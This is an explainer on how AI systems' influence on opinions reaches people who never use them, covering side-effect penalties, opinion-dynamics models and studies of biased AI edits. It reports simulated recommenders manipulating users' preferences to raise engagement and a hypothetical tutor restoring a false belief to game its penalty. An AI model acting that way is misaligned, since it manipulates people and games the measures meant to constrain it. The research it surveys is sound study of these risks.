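# How AI influence on opinion spreads to people who do not use AI

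## What spillover to non-users is, and why a per-user penalty misses it

Chatbots, writing assistants and recommender systems may change the opinions of people who use them, and those people then talk to and write for people who use none of these tools. Spillover to non-users is the resulting change in the non-users' opinions. For example, a woman who opposes a proposed congestion charge discusses it with a chatbot and ends up in favour. She later argues for it over dinner with her brother, who has never used a chatbot, and he becomes somewhat less hostile to the idea. The chatbot contributed to his change of opinion, but its maker has no record of him.

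The woman is a direct user, someone who interacts with the AI system. Her brother is a non-user, someone who never interacts with it but may hear from or read people who do. A direct effect is the change in a person's opinion caused by their own use of the system, and a spillover effect is the change caused by other people's use. Direct users can also receive spillover, for instance when two of them discuss what the system told them. The total effect is the difference in a whole population's opinions between a world with the system and a world without it.

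That last comparison is hard to make because a world without the chatbot still contains newspapers, colleagues and campaigners, so the woman might have changed her mind anyway. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an experiment on online survey participants, leaves open how often AI persuasion takes the place of other persuasion, and for whom. Until someone finds that out, we can't convert the effect of one conversation into a net effect on society.

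### Two routes to a non-user

At the dinner table, a user whose own opinion has changed talks to others. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) studied people who talked with an opinionated chatbot and later with another person. The chatbots affected participants' opinions and how they communicated, and interviews and other qualitative material suggested that they also affected which features of the human partner participants paid attention to. These are all changes in the user, and spillover also requires a change in the listener. The user also has to speak up before the effect fades, since the persuasive effects in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* decayed substantially within months, whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

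The other route is through text that AI helps people write. Suppose a neighbour writes three blunt lines about the congestion charge and asks an assistant to improve them. The published version is smoother and a little more favourable to the charge than the neighbour is. The brother's opinion can shift when he reads it, even if the neighbour's own opinion hasn't changed. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication, which *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) defines as interaction in which an AI system helps to produce or transform human messages. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which automatic reply suggestions changed how people wrote to each other and increased their trust in their partners.

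*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested how AI assistants affect the stance of a post. It had language models from five families draft and improve posts on 13 contested topics, starting from human-written arguments and posts. In its mathematical model and simulations, a bias in such edits can grow as it passes through a network. Readers have received less attention. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) studied both posters and readers in an experiment with four kinds of AI help on a purpose-built discussion platform. All four kinds increased the number of "dislikes", and suggested replies also drew more "love" reactions, but these reactions do not show whether readers changed their opinions on the subject.

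Tracking users lets a designer at least observe where influence by the first route started, but it can miss influence by the second, because the readers' opinions may change while the user's stays the same.

### Side-effect penalties and baselines

A side-effect penalty is a cost that designers subtract from an AI system's score for changes it causes outside its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the general form for reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives

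task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from the baseline state),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. In one of their examples an agent has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the seconds saved. It does not outweigh the large reward for making an omelette, so an agent with that task still breaks the eggs.

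Designers measure a system's effect against a baseline, which is the course of events without the system. A poor choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible and the penalty counts every irreversible change, whoever makes it. Applied to opinions, this baseline would penalise the system for every change of mind since launch, so the system could reduce its penalty by keeping people's opinions as they were.

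A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating. But an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Similarly, a tutoring program could correct a pupil's false belief, collect its reward, and then restore the false belief to reduce its penalty.

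Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened had it done nothing instead. The penalty then applies to each change only once, when the agent acts. This comparison misses delayed effects unless designers also simulate what follows from the action while the agent does nothing further. Spillover is a delayed effect because the dinner takes place days after the chat. Even with a well-chosen baseline, designers need to forecast how people will affect one another's opinions after the conversation with the AI ends.

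### A worked template from 2022

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to human preferences. The paper predates the mass use of chatbots and deals with recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees. It covers preferences for content, which are only a rough proxy for opinions. It is still a useful template because it describes every step from data to penalty.

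For each user, the platform logs the lists it displayed and the items the user picked. A neural network learns from these histories to predict the next pick in two stages. It first outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences, then an assumed formula for how people choose converts those preferences into a predicted pick. The logs don't record preferences, so the estimates of them depend heavily on that formula. The trained network can then simulate users under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The new recommender produces a list, the network predicts a pick, both are added to the history, and the cycle repeats.

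Carroll and colleagues named a few preference changes they were prepared to trust, called "safe shifts", and flagged any departure from them, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. In the cruder version, they trusted only the user's initial preferences. In the more interesting version, the baseline is natural preference shifts, meaning the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random, which approximates having no recommender.

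Write u for the user's preferences under the recommender at step t, v for the safe preferences at the same step, and x for the item the user picks. All three are lists of numbers, and the product x·u gives the value of the item to the user. The distance between the two histories of preference is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ ],

where E denotes the expected value and the sum runs over time steps. In words, D measures how much more the user values the chosen items than the same user would have valued them with safe preferences. If a video is worth 5 to the woman as she now is, and would have been worth 2 to her as she would otherwise have become, that step adds 3. A change of preference that has no bearing on the chosen items adds nothing.

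During training, designers subtract D from the recommender's engagement score once for each kind of safe shift. This amounts to scoring every item by three versions of the user: the current one, the initial one, and the one who would have developed naturally. The experiments gave the three equal weight.

All the results come from simulation. The simulated users had preferences that vary around a circle. The setup made users in certain regions of the circle more predictable, so recommenders could get more engagement from them. Below, "short-sighted" recommenders maximise the immediate score, and "long-horizon" recommenders maximise the score over the whole interaction.

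| Recommender | Value to present user | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement by shifting users' preferences until its content was worth about nothing by their original ones. The penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

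These figures assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When a learned user model replaced that knowledge, the penalised long-horizon recommender still ranked higher, with a true score of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, so it was better at ranking recommenders than at estimating the size of the harm. The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation. The work is a proof of concept for the method and gives no evidence of how much real recommenders change people.

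Later work still uses an absent or idle system as the comparison, but is less confident that natural shifts are a safe target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing a person if the person's preferences evolve differently than they would have if the system had taken no action. It gives the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but, left alone, never becomes one. An assistant that serves Derek's natural preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he turns out to be miserable as a poet. The paper compares eight objectives of this kind, including the 2022 one, and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

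*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) replaces the penalty with a limit. Its "bounded influence" constraint caps how much a person's expected preferences under the system can differ from those under a baseline policy, both at any single step and summed over time. The baseline can vary with the setting; for an educational program, it might be a human tutor. The paper does not specify the size of the caps and reports no experiments.

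### Where non-users drop out

The formula for D covers one person over time. Carroll and colleagues get a figure for a population by repeating the estimate for each user the recommender has already interacted with and aggregating the results. The brother at the dinner has no history of lists and picks, so the model has no input for him and the aggregate doesn't include him.

The same design mishandles spillover between users. In the model, a user's next internal state depends only on the present state and the list the recommender displays, not on what friends say. If a friend's remarks do change the user, the model counts that change as an effect of the lists or as the user's own drift. The baseline is also flawed, because it gives one user a random recommender but is estimated from the logs of people whose friends all had the real one. Statisticians call it interference when one person's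 treatment changes another person's outcome. A baseline for the total effect would have to remove the system for everyone at once.

Both of the later proposals also start from a single person. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their framework could represent the aggregated preferences of a group, but left that to future research. Kanwal and Tran state that when many people use a system, their preferences evolve together, with indirect effects that optimising for each person separately cannot capture.

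As an invented example, suppose that 3,000 people in a town of 10,000 use a chatbot, which shifts each user's support for the congestion charge by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The 7,000 non-users hear from them and shift by 0.5 points each. Multiplying people by points gives 6,000 person-points for users and 3,500 for non-users, or 9,500 in total. A penalty that adds up shifts over users counts the 6,000 but misses the 3,500, which is 37% of the total.

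The result depends heavily on the pass-on rate, the share of one person's opinion change that appears in a given contact. The town's pass-on rate is 25% if each non-user hears from only one user. The penalty would leave out about 10% of the total if non-users shifted by 0.1 points, and 54% if they shifted by 1 point. If the 3,000 users published AI-edited posts but didn't change their own opinions, the penalty would be zero no matter how much their readers' opinions shifted.

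There are three broad views of this gap. The first is that social networks enlarge AI influence, so a modest bias in what users say or publish becomes a larger shift across the population. The second is that influence fades at each step from person to person, and little of it reaches people who never used the system. The third is that designers should use a penalty to limit the system itself, and should not let safety depend on measuring effects in people they cannot observe.

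## The view that social networks enlarge AI influence

This view rests mainly on mathematical models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they know. Researchers have measured some of the inputs to these models, such as how much an AI assistant slants the posts it edits, but the enlargement itself comes from equations and simulations.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the basic model in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and each person divides their attention in fixed shares among the people they listen to, including themselves. The shares add up to 1. In every round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of what they heard:

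xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t and Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j.

Opinions reach a consensus if the network meets two conditions. It must be strongly connected, meaning that everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people. It must also be aperiodic, so that opinions can't circulate forever. For example, two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion will swap views every round and never agree. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

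The consensus is a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions. A person's weight in that average is their influence weight, which is how much a change in their opinion finally moves the population's average. The influence weights s solve

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ Wᵢⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1.

A person's influence is the attention they receive, with attention from influential people counting more. The list of weights is called the stationary vector of W because multiplying it by W leaves it unchanged.

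In a group of four people, A gives 0.7 of her attention to her own opinion and 0.1 to each of B, C and D. The other three each give 0.7 to their own opinion and 0.3 to A's. A's influence weight is 0.7 times itself plus 0.3 times the combined weight of the others, which works out to 1/2. B, C and D share the remaining half, at 1/6 each.

Now suppose that a single conversation with a chatbot moves A's opinion by 10 points. After one round of averaging, A is 7 points above her old opinion and the others are 3 points above theirs. After three rounds A is at 5.3 and the others are at 4.7, and all four eventually settle at 5. The total shift across the group has doubled from 10 person-points to 20. If B has the conversation instead, all four settle at 1.67 and the total shrinks to 6.7.

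Whether the network enlarges a one-off shift therefore depends on who uses the system. The total grows if journalists, teachers and popular posters use it more than other people do. If the users are a random sample of the population, the total stays the same on average, because influence weights always add up to 1. In a town of 10,000 where a chatbot shifts 3,000 randomly chosen users by 2 points, the shift would spread until everyone had moved by about 0.6 points. The total would still be 6,000 person-points, but most of the change would now be among non-users.

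A single influential source matters more when people are trying to work out a fact. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies people who each start with an independent, noisy estimate of a true value and then average with their neighbours. It proves that a large society converges to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the society grows. If one member keeps a fixed share of the influence, that member's error stays in everyone's opinion however many people join. An AI system that much of a population consults could hold such a share.

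### Sources that never update

After talking to the chatbot, A drifts back towards friends who haven't, which dilutes the shift. This dilution doesn't happen when the source of the shift never updates. Suppose B consults the chatbot every day and stays 10 points above his old opinion whatever his friends think. A, C and D then keep moving until they have shifted by 10 points too, for a total of 40, although B's original influence weight was only 1/6. The gap closes slowly, by between 5% and 6% a round.

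Few people would expect one immovable person to convert everybody he knows. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model that avoids this result by adding stubbornness, the weight a person keeps on their own starting opinion, whatever others say:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness. When it is zero for everyone, the rule is the same as DeGroot's. When it is above zero, each person's starting opinion enters the average again in every round, so people usually settle on different opinions.

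Stubbornness limits the effect of a persistent source. If A, C and D each have a stubbornness of 0.2 and B stays at 10, A settles at 2.3 and the other two at 1.2. A one-off shift has less lasting effect. If the chatbot changes A's current opinion but not her starting opinion, only about 2 person-points remain after ten rounds, and the effect eventually disappears. It lasts only if the conversation changes the starting opinion to which she keeps returning.

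| What happens | Stubbornness | Final shift in A | In B | In C and D, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shifts by 10 once | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| B shifts by 10 once | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| B stays at 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| B stays at 10 | 0.2 for A, C and D | 2.3 | 10 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
| A's current opinion shifts by 10 once | 0.2 for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's starting opinion shifts by 10 | 0.2 for all | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.1 |

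Real populations also have other persistent sources of influence. If nobody is stubborn, but a newspaper keeps C's opinion at 0 while the chatbot keeps B's at 10, A and D settle at 5.

Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulated a contest of this sort. The students in the simulation form opinions about how good an AI tool is. Some use the tool for their assignments and learn from the scores, while others avoid it and learn about it only from classmates. When all the students trusted one another, both groups reached the correct estimate, and the avoiders settled on it sooner. Adding a single student with a fixed, wrong belief made the others waver indefinitely between that belief and the truth, because the users' scores supported the truth while the stubborn classmate kept expressing the wrong belief. Bu and colleagues report users and non-users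 separately, but the opinions are about the tool's own ability, so the simulation does not estimate how far an AI system shifts non-users' opinions on a subject such as a congestion charge.

### How AI edits tilt a post

An AI writing assistant can be a persistent source of influence even if nobody asks for its opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested this with nine language models, all instructed to preserve the user's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers measured bias as the score after editing minus the score before. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B turned a wry post about feminism and wanting a better world, which scored 0.70, into a proud declaration that scored 0.97.

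The model the researchers used for their later simulations, gemma-3-12b-it, tilted Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics, all except atheism. Other models showed broadly similar patterns, though for a few combinations of model and topic the bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

These estimates leave out posts that changed sides, on the assumption that users would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and made the opposite change in only 0.4% of cases. For gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some apparent reversals may be scoring errors, since the software misclassified about 13% of the original Twitter posts and no human participants checked the edits. Including the reversals did not change the overall pattern.

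A designer could not reliably predict the bias in a model's edits by asking for its opinion on the topic. The correlation between the two was moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, the models stated a favourable opinion but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

### The "invisible neighbor"

The same paper then adds these edits to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. People no longer hear their neighbours' actual opinions. They hear what those opinions become after the AI has edited them:

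xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

The function f converts the opinion a person holds into the one that others perceive. For the theory, the researchers gave it a simple form:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν.

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it passes on unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that remains after the edit. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, the AI changes a post that expresses an opinion of 0.40 to one that expresses 0.44.

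Putting this form into the update rule makes each person's new opinion a weighted average of three opinions. With m = 0.9 and a stubbornness of 0.2, the person's starting opinion has a weight of 0.20, the neighbours' real opinions have 0.72, and the AI's neutral point has 0.08. The effect is the same as if everyone had an extra acquaintance whose opinion is always ν. The paper calls this acquaintance an "invisible neighbor". It behaves like B in the case where he never updates, except that everybody hears from it directly.

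The opinions settle at a point that the researchers can compare with the point they would have reached without the AI. The difference is

x̃ − x* = (1 − m)(I − mC)⁻¹(I − Λ)[ν**1** − Wx*].

Here x̃ lists everyone's final opinions with the AI, and x* lists them without it. Λ contains each person's stubbornness, C is shorthand for (I − Λ)W, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

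- The square bracket is the gap between the AI's neutral point and what each person would otherwise hear from their neighbours. It sets the direction of the push.
- (I − Λ) reduces the push for stubborn people.
- (I − mC)⁻¹ equals I + mC + (mC)² and so on, which adds up the influence that arrives through chains of one person, two people and longer.
- (1 − m) is the strength of the edit.

This is a total effect, because x* describes a world in which nobody's posts pass through the AI.

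### When the network enlarges the bias

To find out whether the network enlarges the AI's bias, the paper compares the final shift in the average opinion with the one-off bias. The one-off bias is the average change that the AI would make by editing everyone's starting opinion once, with no social influence afterwards. If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone receives as much attention as they give, the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

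(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, this factor is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. With the same edits and λ = 0.6, it is 0.4 / 0.64, or about 0.63, so the network shrinks the bias.

The factor is the sum of the shifts from repeated rounds. At a stubbornness of 0.2, people absorb 80% of the bias in the first round. They then write new posts from their shifted opinions, and the AI edits those too. Each round adds 72% as much as the one before, because 90% of an earlier shift remains after the edit and readers absorb 80% of that. The total, 0.8 + 0.58 + 0.41 and so on, comes to 2.9. At a stubbornness of 0.6, each round adds only 36% as much as the last, and the total stays below 1.

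Suppose support for the congestion charge averages 40 on a 100-point scale and the AI's neutral point is 80. The one-off bias is 4 points. With the less stubborn population, average support settles at 51.4, so a minority position becomes a narrow majority one. With the more stubborn population, it settles at 42.5.

The break-even stubbornness is m/(1 + m), which is 0.47 when m is 0.9. Since m is always below 1, the break-even stubbornness is always below 0.5, so in this model the network can't enlarge the bias if people keep half or more of the weight on their starting opinions.

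A large factor also doesn't guarantee a large shift. If the edits are much heavier, with m = 0.5, the factor at a stubbornness of 0.2 falls from 2.9 to 1.3. But the one-off bias in the example rises to 20 points, and average support goes up by about 27 points instead of 11. To judge how much harm an assistant does, designers need to know the shift as well as the factor.

### Simulations on real social networks

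The formula for the factor assumes that the AI edits everyone's posts. To study what happens when only some people use the AI, the researchers simulated opinions on a sample of the Twitter network with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They chose a fraction of users at random as adopters, whose posts always pass through gemma-3-12b-it, and left everyone else's posts unedited. The network and the AI's edits came from real data, but the opinions and levels of stubbornness were artificial. Each simulated user began with a broadly favourable or broadly unfavourable view, and the researchers varied the proportion of each.

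They ran the simulation for 100 rounds and compared a network with 60% adopters to one with none. On abortion, the average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was greatest when users were not very stubborn, the two camps were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. Samples from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. The 8.9 figure is the largest ratio across the settings they tried, so it isn't a forecast for a typical platform.

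In a further version, people could become less stubborn when their neighbours disagreed with them, and less likely to use the AI as their own views became more extreme. The more readily people with extreme views stopped using the AI, the further the average opinion moved in the AI's direction.

The paper reports only averages for the whole network and gives no separate result for non-adopters, the people who don't use the assistant. In its equations, using the assistant changes how other people perceive a user's opinion but doesn't affect how that user updates. This implies that two people who are equally stubborn, start with the same opinion and follow the same accounts will shift their opinions by the same amount, even if only one of them uses the assistant.

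In the congestion-charge example, if 60% of people use the assistant and everyone hears the same mix of posts, the opinions of users and non-users both move by 7.7 points. The example assumes that using the assistant does not directly change a user's own opinion, so all of the change is spillover. A per-user penalty would miss the change among non-users, and would count the change among users only if designers also traced what those users had read from other people.

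This makes the model a clear illustration of influence through AI-edited text, but probably an incomplete account. People may also persuade themselves when they accept an edited version of their own words. The model leaves this out, so it may understate the shift in users' opinions. It also assumes that readers respond the same way to edited and unedited posts with the same stance. If readers discount text that sounds like AI, the model overstates the shift in everyone's opinions.

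### Who sets the direction of the bias

A platform can enlarge its influence in this way only if it can control the direction of the edits. To test this, the researchers audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the language model Grok to add context to other people's posts. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and ran X's published instructions on each post five times. Each answer contained three claims, and another language model classified all 1,170 claims by stance.

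For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the one that asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", they could no longer detect a significant bias. That single instruction therefore tilted the output on this topic, whether or not X intended it to.

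The audit covered one topic, using posts from 2016, and measured Grok's text but not readers' opinions. People who request an explanation are direct users, so the feature would affect non-users only if those readers later passed on what they had learned. By contrast, a post edited with a writing assistant reaches non-users immediately. LinkedIn offered such an assistant for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

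### The AI as a member of the network

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach non-users by another path. They add an AI to a DeGroot network as an extra member that learns from people and also influences them. It has no opinion of its own. Its output is a running average of the opinions in its training data:

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ(t).

Here a is the output, αᵢ is person i's share of the training data, and ρ is the share of the old output that survives each update. People then combine the output with what they hear from others:

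xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βᵢ·a(t),

where βᵢ is the weight that person i gives to the AI.

Their Proposition 1 sets out when everyone still reaches a consensus. The human network must be strongly connected and aperiodic, the AI must keep learning from people without discarding all of its past output, and nobody may rely on the AI alone. Beyond that, the sum of all the βs need only be greater than zero, so one user is enough. In the proof, the AI influences that user, who influences everyone else directly or through chains of acquaintances. People with a β of zero therefore end up at the same consensus as people who consult the AI every day.

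This conclusion about non-users follows from the proposition, but the paper doesn't pursue it. Its main model and its formula for the consensus both assume that everyone relies on the AI at least a little. The four-person network can show what happens when most people don't. Suppose that only B uses the AI and gives it 30% of his attention, that the AI trains only on what D writes, and that half of its old output survives each update. D's influence on the final consensus rises from 0.17 to 0.27. If D had started with an opinion 10 points higher, all four people, including A and C, who never use the AI, would finish 2.7 points higher, compared with 1.67 without the AI.

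In this model, the AI increases the influence of those who are well represented in its training data and reduces everyone else's. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that if the AI retrains too quickly on opinions it has already influenced, virtually no choice of training weights improves what people learn across the full range of plausible networks. If it retrains more slowly, some choices do improve learning across that range.

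Once opinions have reached a consensus, a researcher who compared users with non-users would find no difference between them and could wrongly conclude that the AI had changed nothing. But the proposition doesn't cover how long it takes to reach a consensus, and in a large network with few links between communities, it could take longer than the issue stays in the news.

### Do people really average opinions?

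The main objection is that these results assume a rule for how people influence one another. If everyone averages the opinions they hear, the rule itself guarantees that part of any bias will spread through the network. The models described here also assume that people keep listening to one another however far apart their opinions are. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. A simulation with 81,000 users does not test the averaging rule, because every simulated user follows it.

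*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* replies that human-subject experiments and real-world data have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model, citing work that includes research on small groups, book clubs and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This reasonably defends the model as a description of people who discuss a subject with one another, but the evidence doesn't cover the AI that the new model adds, which edits what people hear. The paper calls for a large user study on an online platform to measure the network-level effect.

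Long-term evidence is also hard to find. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortage of data tracking real people's opinions over time as a basic obstacle to validating such models. Surveys are too infrequent, laboratory experiments tend to be small and artificial, and social media data are noisy and hard to match to a well-defined network.

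As a substitute, the researchers had groups of five language models discuss a fictional person for 20 rounds, then checked how closely the models' scored opinions followed the averaging rules. DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.009, while the error for Mistral Large was 1.10. But the prompts told the models to combine other participants' messages with their own previous opinions, so a good fit partly reflects the instructions and is weak evidence about humans.

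Even if experiments confirmed that people combine opinions by weighted averaging, the size of the effect would still be unknown, because it depends on how stubborn people are about the subject. If stubbornness about a congestion charge is near 0.2, the network almost triples the AI's bias, but if it is near 0.6, the bias shrinks by more than a third.

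## The view that influence fades before it reaches non-users

Second-hand influence can shrink quickly even when everyone passes on part of what they hear. If each person passes on 25% of their shift, a chatbot that shifts a user by 2 points shifts her brother by 0.5, his colleague by about 0.13 and the colleague's wife by 0.03. The combined shift still grows at each step if everyone influences more than four new people, because four shifts of a quarter the size add up to the original. But friends tend to know one another, so new people become scarce after a few steps.

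In an averaging model, some of the shift in users' opinions always reaches non-users, at least for a while. The shift can stop spreading altogether in bounded-confidence models, where people ignore opinions far from their own, and in threshold models, where people change their minds only once enough of their contacts have. Both kinds of model describe influence between humans and long predate chatbots.

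### Friends who stop listening

Models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with others' tend to end in universal agreement, which real communities seldom reach. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked what assumptions would produce a lasting split in such a model. One answer is that people average only with those whose views are already close to theirs. The largest difference in opinion at which others still influence a person is called that person's confidence radius, written ε. Two research groups independently presented models of this kind in 2000 (Lorenz, 2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*).

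Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, have everyone average at the same time:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 / nᵢ(t)) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over everyone j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε.

Here nᵢ(t) is the number of people within range of person i, including i. Everyone within range counts equally, but who is within range can change from one round to the next. This makes the model much harder to solve than DeGroot's, so Hegselmann and Krause explored it largely through simulations.

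In the other model, by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, two people meet at random. The University of Frankfurt's *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence*, an online simulation, uses a version in which they either meet halfway or ignore each other:

xᵢ(t+1) = ½ (xᵢ(t) + xⱼ(t)) if |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| < ε, and xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) otherwise.

Suppose a user's support for the congestion charge is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, her friend's is 0.4, and both have a confidence radius of 0.2. Without a chatbot, one conversation moves both to 0.45 under either rule. The table shows what happens if a chatbot shifts the user's support before they talk.

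| User's opinion after the chat | Gap to the friend | Friend's opinion after they talk | Spillover to the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no AI) | 0.10 | 0.45 | none |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.475 | +0.025 |
| 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.49 | +0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

A larger direct effect can therefore produce less spillover. When the chatbot moves the user to 0.7, the friend stops listening and stays at 0.4. Without the chatbot he would have moved to 0.45, so he ends up less favourable to the charge than he would have been. A researcher who only compared his opinions before and after would record no effect.

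If the user and the friend have a mutual friend at 0.55, the same chat can raise the friend's support when the three talk in a group and lower it when they talk in pairs. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the mutual friend hears both of the others in the same round and brings them back within range of each other. All three settle at 0.55, compared with 0.483 if the chatbot had left the user at 0.5. Under the pairwise rule, the mutual friend has to meet one of them first. If he meets the friend, the two of them move to 0.475, which is out of range of the user at 0.7. If he meets the user, those two move to 0.625, which is out of range of the friend at 0.4. Either way, the friend ends up below 0.483.

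Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, opinions stop moving after a finite number of rounds. By then, any two people either agree exactly or are more than ε apart, a result that *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) summarises. Camps with different opinions no longer influence each other, so a chatbot that slightly shifts people in one camp leaves the others unaffected, unless the shift brings somebody within ε of another camp.

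Small errors in the radius can produce large errors in a forecast. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase in the radius turned a consensus into five clusters. One would expect a wider radius to bring people together, because they listen to more of their neighbours.

It is also uncertain how well the assumption fits real people. *Interaction Network, State Space and Control in Social Dynamics* (2016) describes models that assume the opposite, that distant opinions influence people more strongly, which makes consensus more likely. Evidence to decide between the two assumptions is limited, and Reji (2026) notes in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* that research on opinion dynamics has produced far more theory than empirical work.

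### When one friend is not enough

Some decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to sign a petition or put a poster in the window. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled such decisions using thresholds. In his main example, a riot, a person's threshold is the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. Instigators have a threshold of 0%, and people who would never riot have one of 100%.

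*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a network model in which people look only at their own contacts and adopt a behaviour once more than a set fraction of them have done so. Sociologists call the process complex contagion when a single contact isn't enough, as it is for a flu virus. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that a friendship between two distant communities can carry news but often fails to carry a behaviour, because the person at the far end has only one contact who has adopted it.

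Picture twelve people around a table, each of whom talks to the two people on their left and the two on their right. They will back the congestion charge once at least two of these four contacts do. A chatbot persuades two people:

- If the two sit on opposite sides of the table, nobody else has two contacts in favour, and nothing more happens.
- If they sit side by side, the person on each side of the pair has two contacts in favour and joins them. The next person on each side follows, and after five rounds all twelve support the charge.

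With DeGroot's averaging rule, the seating wouldn't affect the final total, because everyone at this table has the same influence weight. If people have thresholds instead, the seating determines whether ten non-users change their minds or none do. Clustering doesn't guarantee a cascade, because if people need three contacts in favour, even five chatbot users in a row persuade nobody else.

Persuaded users are unlikely to stay isolated if the chatbot persuades many people. Suppose it persuades 2% of a large population at random and everyone has four contacts. Only about 1 person in 430 then has at least two persuaded contacts. If it persuades 30%, about 35% of people do. Thresholds therefore give more reason to expect influence to fade when a system is weak or little used than when it persuades a large share of people.

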